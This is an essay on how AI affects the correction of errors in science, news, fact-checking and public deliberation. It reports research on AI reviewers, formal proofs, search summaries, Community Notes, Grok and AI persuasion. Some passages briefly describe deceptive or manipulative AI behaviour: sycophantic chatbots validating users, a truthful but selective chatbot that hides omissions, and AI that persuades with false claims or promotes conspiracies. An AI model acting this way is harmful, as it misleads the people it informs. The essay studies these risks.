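### Searching papers for mistakes

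Peer review normally ends at publication, but errors remain in published papers. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a figure that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. Human experts checked 316 of these and confirmed 263, or 83%. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, the system found 60%. These rates suggest that a typical published paper still contains six or seven mistakes after peer review (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60).

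Most of the mistakes were minor. A more serious one overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, which the system detected because it had learned the true size in training. The number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully account for the increase, since the number also rose when the system read only the first ten pages. But the count doesn't show whether authors had become more careless, reviewers more tired or papers more complicated.

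Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, compared several systems by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best one, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together they caught 93. So although AI reviewers' judgments are more alike than people's, models from different companies still differ enough to make a second review worthwhile. A second review is also cheap, since GPT-5.5 cost about four cents per error caught.

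All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would wonder whether the authors had tried many analyses and kept the one that worked. Omissions are hard to catch because the sentences that remain are all true, and Chandra and colleagues' truthful but selective chatbot was hard to catch for the same reason. Scientists who want to mislead, or who have misled themselves, often leave things out.

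Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could decide whether these tools are practical. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments will have identified real faults in the original papers, but someone has to read them all to find out. Baumann and colleagues cite false-alarm rates of up to 35% for similar tools.

Authors have a good reason to do that reading before they submit. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers in the days before the ICML 2026 deadline, according to ICML. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) quotes one author whose proof turned out to be invalid and another who rewrote an important claim. Testimonials can't show how often this happens. Errors that authors fix in private don't appear in peer review records, so published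 records may understate how much AI already helps correct scientific errors. These authors were also asking for criticism, which is the opposite of the third step.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether an argument is valid. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only when every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, as *PaperFormalizer* (2026) explains. Translating a paper into a form that Lean can read used to take an expert weeks or longer. AI has made it possible to translate whole branches of mathematics.

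The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, and the classification lists them. The original proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that Lean had checked in full. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

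Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the team found a fault in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), the fault was in a 1986 proof by the mathematician Walter, which relied on a claim that is false for one group. The site counts 34 serious logical discrepancies in the human proofs altogether. To repair this one, Axiom worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and proved a new theorem. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true, although its proof was wrong.

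The fault had survived for 40 years in a proof that a lot of later mathematics relies on. Another gap in the classification was already there when mathematicians announced the result in 1983, and closing it took until 2004 and more than 1,200 pages. By comparison, 24 days is a large improvement in how fast a field can find its mistakes.

Human readers miss such faults partly because they fill in unstated conditions and correct misprints without noticing, whereas a formal proof has to spell everything out. A team led from Tsinghua University, working separately on the same classification, also found conflicting definitions in two classic texts, according to China Science Daily (2026). By August it had formalised four major theorems in about seven months. A team of 15 people had taken six years to formalise one of the four.

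Trust in a famous author can also hide a gap in a proof. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem holds that two people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's current opinions, cannot agree to disagree. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a copy of an article in Fortune, reports that Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. The Harvard economist Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about it. They replied that the assumption made sense and that Aumann must know it. Longino's warning about assumptions that a whole community shares applies here, and a proof checker provides a rare outside check that an author's reputation does not affect.

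These successes corrected people's reasons more than their conclusions. The Unbalanced Group Theorem was true all along, but the check changed whether mathematicians were justified in relying on it. Correcting reasons matters because some wrong proofs support false theorems, but it isn't the same as a society giving up a widespread false belief.

A checker can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The genuine formal proof, by Anthropic's Claude, runs to 13 million lines. Developers have since fixed the bug. If all of mathematics came to depend on one checker, such a bug could become a serious shared error, though anyone can run existing proofs through the corrected version. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *PaperFormalizer*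 describes a tool that asks the author to decide what the paper claims whenever a statement has more than one reading.

### Finding errors and judging importance

AI is much better at some parts of a reviewer's job than others. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on 783 versions of published papers, each with one flaw that a language model had planted. Another model judged whether each review identified the flaw.

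| Kind of flaw | Caught by one simple request | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of results | 52% | 75% |
| Story (the paper's overall argument) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The low figure for significance partly reflects flaws that the system noticed but left out of its final review. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance flaws, but some were lost when the system compiled the review. Deciding which criticisms to include also requires judging their importance. In the written comments on the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

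The difference probably comes from how people and machines can learn each skill. A computer can check a proof within minutes, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts and discard those that fail. Nobody can score a judgement of importance that quickly, because whether a result matters depends on what others do with it over many years. A model trained on past judgements also learns what was fashionable, along with what was right.

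People are not very good at predicting a paper's influence either. According to Baumann and colleagues, a retrospective analysis of one NeurIPS conference found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were later cited. But human reviewers favor different ideas, so an unfashionable one may still find a supporter. If reviewers who think alike all undervalue the same idea, resubmitting it elsewhere won't help.

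AI could therefore take over the search for wrong formulas and missing steps, so that human reviewers can concentrate on what matters. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that reviewers would lose their skill instead, a worry that resembles the knowledge-collapse model. Checking the details is also how many reviewers come to understand a paper well enough to judge whether it matters. An experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 may help show which effect is stronger. It assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with AI and minimal guidance, or with AI and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

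## Journalism, public reference sites and automated fact-checking

Conferences send papers to reviewers whether or not anyone wants to read them, but journalism depends on readers. News organisations correct errors in public and pay for much of that work with the advertising and subscriptions that readers' visits bring in. Volunteer reference sites such as Wikipedia need visits too, because some readers become contributors. AI could therefore reduce the supply of public correction, even without flattering anyone, by answering questions well enough that people stop visiting these sites. Chatbots and automated fact-checkers could also replace some of what is lost if they catch enough errors themselves.

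### News from chatbots

Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Growth came mostly from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in the UK or the US.

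People's use of these chatbots is moderately encouraging. Among those who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask how reliable a source is. Only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or nearly half of those users, said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story. For search engines, the figure was 19% of all respondents. The institute warns that people may overstate how often they click.

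News organisations were losing their direct audience anyway. In 2026, for the first time, more people got online news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own sites and apps (51%). The report behind these figures describes the change as a gradual drift, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Only 1% of people use AI as their main news source, so it can't have caused much of this change.

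### Clicks lost to AI summaries

Search engines are a more serious threat to publishers than chatbots, because so many readers arrive through them. In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, AI-written answers placed above the usual links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of users, who clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. But people might have clicked less on these searches even without an overview, so the comparison can't show how much the overviews reduced clicks.

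Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, showing it reduced clicks on ordinary results from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a fall of 38% that the researchers later revised to 39.8%. On other searches, the two groups behaved alike. People with overviews did not search more often to make up for the lost clicks, and they found searching no easier or more useful.

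The 38% applies only to searches with an overview, which were 42% of the total. If those searches would otherwise have drawn as many clicks per search as the rest, websites lost about 16% of their clicks overall (0.42 × 38%).

Wikipedia's loss was smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German, whose readers mostly live in countries that did not get AI Overviews until 2025. Before May 2024, the average English article got 4,222 visits a month from search engines. Over the rest of the year it got 3,559, or 16% fewer. Visits to the German versions fell by 11%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute the difference, about 5%, to AI Overviews, which leaves roughly two thirds of the English decline to other causes such as the season. A comparison with French articles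 gave almost the same result.

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, they made about 14% fewer visits from search. Overviews were also rarer then, appearing in 18% of searches by the panel in *Investigating Click Behaviors*, compared with 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment in early 2026, though the two samples differ.

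Losses at individual publishers are harder to interpret. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But Google didn't release AI Overviews to the American public until two years into that period. Google also doesn't show the overviews for many breaking news searches, so explainers and reference pages probably lose more traffic than news reports do.

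Publishers lose readers and revenue through a different mechanism from validation. They lose the click whether the summary flatters the reader or contradicts her, and an accurate summary may lose a publisher more clicks than a poor one because fewer people need to look further. Removing all sycophancy from AI would not bring those readers back. Lost revenue leads directly to the fourth of the five steps, weaker institutions, as accurate advice does in the knowledge-collapse model. None of these studies measured whether fewer visits lead to fewer corrections. The closure of local newspapers gives more direct evidence on that question.

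British regulators have proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would help much, because links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of clicks. A publisher that opts out will still appear beneath a summary based on other sources.

### Why a private answer is harder to correct

Suppose 1,000 people get the same wrong answer to a question, and about ten of them know enough to notice. If the answer is on a public page, only one of the ten needs to post a correction for everyone who comes later to see it. If each person instead gets the answer in a private chat, the ten who notice can't pass the correction on to the other 990, who go on believing the error.

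An AI company that learns of a mistake can fix it for all its users in one update, whereas many readers of a newspaper's original story never see the correction. But the company has to find out about the mistake first, and outsiders can't search its users' private chats for errors as they can search an encyclopedia.

The best-studied move from public to private answers is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two 2024 studies that found less participation and fewer questions there after ChatGPT's launch. The site was already declining, so in one of these studies del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to get, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little use. Within six months of the launch, activity on Stack Overflow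 had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. The votes posts received did not change much, so programmers don't seem to have taken only their trivial questions elsewhere.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025) that compared Wikipedia articles by how closely they resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. Readership fell more for the articles with the closest resemblance. The evidence that people also edited those articles less was weaker. The distinction matters because an encyclopedia can lose many readers and still correct its errors, as long as enough editors stay.

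AI doesn't always reduce public discussion. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that the numbers of comments and commenters rose in Reddit communities after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. The overviews often link to Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Whether AI draws people away from a public forum or sends them to it may depend partly on where a company chooses to link.

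### How accurate the substitute is

The accuracy of AI answers matters more if people now rely on them instead of newspapers and websites. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy.

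Those assistants are now well over a year old, and the markers worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. The study also didn't mark human journalism by the same standard, so it can't show that readers would have been better informed elsewhere. Still, the sourcing problems are a bad sign for error-correction, because readers have trouble checking a claim when they don't know where it came from.

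Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured what people end up believing, which counts of faulty answers don't show. Their paper, *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the first trial, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, half of them false. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. Chatbots and search engines were about equally effective at increasing belief in the true statements and reducing belief in the false ones. The chatbot group finished 6% to 10% sooner.

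The trial's best estimate is that chatbots and search were about equally effective, but it doesn't prove that they were. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's beliefs by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 in favor of chatbots, with a range of uncertainty from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

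In a separate trial with 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed. Their knowledge improved about as much as that of people using the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that affirming chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. The difference may be due to the task, since Luettgau's participants were looking up facts while Rathje's were discussing their opinions. Someone who asks a sycophantic chatbot for crime figures may still get the right ones. If so, validation distorts people's knowledge less than it distorts their confidence in their opinions.

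All of this supports the hypothesis that AI will strengthen error-correction, but any such benefit depends on the sources that AI learns from. The chatbots in the trial could provide information about immigration and crime because people had collected and published the figures.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

The largest attempt to automate public correction is Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

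To find such notes, an algorithm first learns from past ratings which raters tend to agree. This places each rater on a scale that roughly matches left and right. It then breaks every rating into parts:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Only the note's helpfulness counts towards displaying it. Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes.

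| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Share of all 100 who approve | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A simple vote would choose note A. The algorithm attributes most of A's support to its slant and gives it a score based roughly on the last column, so note B wins. The algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before X can display it.

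This design directly addresses entrenched disagreement, but it keeps a true note hidden if one side refuses to accept it. It can also let through a mistake that both sides share, as we would expect from Longino's argument about shared assumptions. According to Fortune (2025), more than 90% of notes never appeared, and those that did took an average of 14 days to appear. Notes work fairly well when they do appear. In one study, reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared.

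Agreement is also harder to reach on political posts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, about. Other things being equal, the odds that X displayed a note were about 29% lower for posts about politics than for other posts, and about 76% higher for posts about science.

### When AI writes the notes

X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. An AI writer must first submit 50 practice notes and pass automated checks that the links work and that the notes avoid abuse and opinion. It then chooses which posts to write about from lists of those that users have questioned. The raters are still all people, and if they find an AI writer's notes helpful, it may submit more a day.

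AI writers soon did much of the work. They wrote 7.4% of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the think tank R Street. By June, a single program built by X's own staff was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those on display. Its builders, Miller, Baxter and colleagues, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that when the program and another writer both proposed a note for the same post, the program proposed its note first 60% of the time.

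R Street found that raters judged 18% of AI-written notes helpful enough to display, more than double the rate for human-written notes. Much of that advantage probably arises because AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

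That comparison is unfair to the AI notes, because they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, the AI notes did better. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them about 1 point higher. The advantage was clear for posts about health and conspiracy theories, but small or absent for posts containing AI-generated material, where there is often no authoritative source to cite.

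AI notes might replace ones that people would have written. Miller and colleagues call them additive because 42% of posts with a displayed note had proposals only from AI. That doesn't rule out replacement, since a volunteer who sees a good note already there has no reason to write another. A rough calculation suggests that people did write fewer of the notes that were displayed. The number of notes reaching display each day grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. If people wrote at most 48% of them, as in June, the number written by people fell by at least 11% (0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89). That loss is much smaller than the overall gain, and human participation was already falling. By Indicator's count, 63% of volunteers who joined in early 2023 were still writing six months later, compared with 44% of those who joined in late 2024.

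X's program learns from human approval, the same kind of signal that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Its developers trained it on notes that raters had found helpful, and it deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. But a note needs approval from both sides, so it can't succeed by flattering one and losing the other. Requiring approval from both sides may be the most useful idea here for building a less sycophantic chatbot, though it would push the chatbot towards statements that nobody objects to.

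The arrangement protects less well against shared error. Models from the company that runs X now write half the corrections that the platform's users see. Human raters can still reject any note, but only if they check it. Li and Bakker measured whether people liked the notes, not whether they were true. The best-known accuracy figure, that 97% of the notes in a sample about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, dates from 2024, before AI wrote any notes. A false note can also do harm before people finish rating it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how people shared a screenshot of a mistaken note about MSNBC's protest footage while the note's rating was still unsettled.

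### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Users of X can also get a verdict without waiting for volunteers, by replying to a post and asking Grok whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Grok's median response time was under three minutes in Bobek and colleagues' sample, whereas the first displayed note, if any, typically appeared 21 hours after the post.

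Professional fact-checkers often disagree with Grok's verdicts, but they also often disagree with one another. On 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the humans agreed among themselves 64% of the time. Later figures from the same team, covering 188 posts, put Grok's agreement with the humans at 57.9% and the humans' agreement with one another at 59.3%. These later figures suggest that asking Grok was then about as good as asking one more fact-checker, though the small samples leave considerable doubt.

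In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, reading an AI fact-check improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But people's responses depended on their party when they knew the verdict came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are also much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. When both chatbots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. Republicans and Democrats could therefore come to believe different things by trusting different chatbots, even if neither chatbot flattered its users.

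There are reasons to think this hasn't gone far. Republicans, like Democrats, asked more often about posts by Republicans, which means many Republicans were checking their own side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that earlier research found fact-checks work consistently well across party lines, though it adds that partisan preferences may influence how people respond to corrections from chatbots.

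Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot do because X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Confirmation matters because a society can be wrong by rejecting a true claim as well as by accepting a false one. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, none of which X could show. But Grok's answers were often hard to check, because only 30% named a source or gave a link.

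Few people see these verdicts, although they are public. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's median reply got 44 views and no response. If one reader in a hundred can spot a mistake, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 44 readers could do so is about 36% (1 − 0.99⁴⁴). That chance is higher than in a private chat but far lower than on a popular encyclopedia page. Questions to Grok also did not seem to alert the volunteers. In data from spring 2025, posts that drew more questions were no more likely to get a displayed note.

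X has since connected the two systems. When users ask Grok whether a post is true, X now uses their questions to help choose which posts the AI note writers see, so one person's question in a little-read reply can lead to a correction shown to every reader of the post. This was still rare at the start of 2026, when X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied. AI writers were producing far fewer notes then than by June.

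## Debate and public deliberation

People in public deliberation have to answer each other, unlike the volunteers who rate Community Notes, but deliberation is slow and expensive to organise. Researchers have therefore tried AI as a mediator between people with different opinions, and as an opponent that argues with them individually. Others have studied what happens to political argument when people let a chatbot write their side.

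### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had groups of about five people use it to discuss British policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members of a group never talk to one another. Each deals privately with the machine, and a question takes about 15 minutes:

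1. Each member writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. The machine treats the predicted rankings as votes and holds a simulated election.
4. Members rank the drafts that did best, and then write criticisms of the winner.
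5. The machine drafts new statements in light of the criticisms and holds another simulated election. Members rank the results, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The election protects minorities less than one might expect. Suppose three of five members rank statement A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank them in reverse. B is everyone's second choice and looks like the compromise. But A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, the example voting rule in a later essay on the machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* Community Notes, which is designed to reward support from both sides, would favour B.

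The criticisms protect the minority. Tessler and colleagues estimated how far each statement leaned towards each side of a divided group. The minority made up 29% of such groups on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Members preferred the revised statement about two times in three. In a separate experiment, people also preferred it to a second draft by a version of the machine that was not given their criticisms, so they didn't prefer it just because it came later.

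The experiments involved 5,734 people, most of them from an online recruitment site. In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with a bonus for writing statements that the others liked. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. That margin is narrow, and the human mediators were amateurs who never got to revise their statements after criticism. The machine's practical advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

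Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of people on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. When one person joins the majority in a group split three to two, the score rises by 40 points, so one such change in every five groups would produce the same average rise.

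In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their groups became no less divided. The paper describes this as a direct exchange of views, but these people did not hold a discussion either. The result therefore shows that mediation reduces division more than reading and rating strangers' opinions does, but not that AI mediation reduces it more than a conversation would. When a human mediator's statement won, opinions converged by a similar amount, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

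### Agreement without fact-checking

A group can converge on a mistake. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The majority side grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved towards the larger side somewhat more often than away from it. If most members start out with the same false belief, the machine will probably usually produce a well-written statement of that belief.

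The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Unlike real assemblies, it included no expert testimony. On several questions, opinion shifted in the same direction in groups that had no contact with one another. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. None of these questions has an agreed answer, so nobody can say whether opinion improved.

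Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to argue as they see fit. The essay on the machine warns that a statement generated to win approval from a thousand people might be short and bland. The essay suggests finding common ground first at tables of ten, then between tables, so that people could inspect the statement at each level.

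Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that people can agree on a conclusion without sharing any of the reasoning behind it. To see whether language models reason together, Flechtner pooled results from 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five copies of a model, on topics that citizens' assemblies had debated. The discussions were as respectful and well justified as human ones. But the models began with only about a third of the diversity of opinion found among people, and telling them to play different characters did not make them deliberate as people do.

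This objection is weak against the Habermas Machine, where people supply the opinions and judge the result. It is stronger against *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf because participants have too little time to keep reading and writing. This would save people time, but it could also remove the unusual opinions that make deliberation worth having.

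Stanford University's online platform takes a more modest approach and leaves the arguing to people. Its software manages the speaking queue for video discussions, ideally of 8 to 15 people, and privately encourages quiet members to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has neglected. Its developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. They also describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, which suggests that software can do much of a moderator's job without adding opinions to the discussion.

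### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

If everyone in a group shares a false belief, somebody has to bring in outside evidence to correct it. A 2024 experiment used a chatbot to do this with people who believed conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory, explained the evidence for it and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then answered that person's own evidence over several turns. Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, but this one reduced belief by 0.79 standard deviations in one sample and 1.15 in another, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

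In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why their earlier experiment had worked so well. They repeated it with 2,193 Americans, removing one possible cause at a time. In separate versions, they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, cut its replies to about half their length, and replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. The effect persisted in all these versions. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

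So believers did respond to evidence, which many psychologists had thought unlikely. Warmth and back-and-forth conversation seem to have mattered much less. However, each version in the larger experiment had only about 130 people, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a small reduction. Costello and colleagues think a person with the same facts might do as well. But few people have those facts, because a believer may cite any of hundreds of details about a collapsing building or a vaccine trial, and no human expert can answer them all.

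This is the best evidence for the hypothesis that AI will strengthen collective error-correction. The participants were fairly confident in beliefs that evidence clearly contradicts. But they were taking a paid survey and had to explain their reasons before the AI could answer them. A chatbot can't answer someone's reasons if they never raise the subject with it.

### Persuasive whether or not it is right

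The same skill can also mislead people, according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which cites that paper, compared AI's persuasive skill with that of the best human persuaders the researchers could find. The study covered 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policies that the persuader had to defend.

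The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Letting the debaters practise against the AI and study its replies did not significantly improve their results.

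The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters', its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. For both people and AI, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up.

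This changes how we should read the conspiracy experiments, because people respond both to evidence and to claims that only look like evidence. The AI made 37 claims on average, too many for people to check in a quarter of an hour. Whether it corrects errors or spreads them therefore depends mostly on whether its claims are true.

A little algebra makes the condition exact. Suppose a fraction *t* of people already hold the correct view on a question, the AI argues for the correct view with probability *p*, and it converts a fraction *c* of those it argues against. The share of people who are right then changes, on average, by

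*c* × [*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*] = *c*(*p* − *t*).

The AI helps only if it is right more often than the people it talks to. If 60% of people are right and the AI converts 48% of those who disagree with it, an AI that is right 90% of the time raises the share who are right by about 14 percentage points on average. An AI that is right 40% of the time lowers that share by about 10 points. Making the AI more persuasive increases the size of the gain or loss but cannot turn one into the other.

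For a widely held error, *t* is low, so even a moderately accurate AI should help. But AI learns largely from what people have written, so it is more likely to be wrong where most people are wrong. It would then defend the error more fluently than any human could against the few people who had noticed it.

Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with an AI about a policy question therefore has a limited lasting effect, whether the AI is mistaken or well informed. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the study did not test them.

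### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

Most people use chatbots that have not been instructed to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the effects of such chatbots with those of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, and questions experts who disagree. Organisers record the participants' opinions before and after. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly.

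For the comparison, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of them discussed a policy topic from one of four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest chatted about travel. The topics covered 65 proposals on matters such as taxes, nuclear power and how chatbots should behave. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy chats, but not after the travel chats. By this standard, the chatbots moved average opinion in a sensible direction.

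The chats did not bring the parties together. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After the chats, it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. Judging from the reported significance level, the chats could have narrowed the gap by at most about half as much as the polls did.

The two findings are compatible because average opinion can move without changing the gap between the parties. If support for a proposal rises from 7 to 7.5 among Democrats and from 4 to 4.5 among Republicans, average support rises by half a point, but the parties remain 3 points apart. To close the gap, people on each side have to learn something that moves them towards the other.

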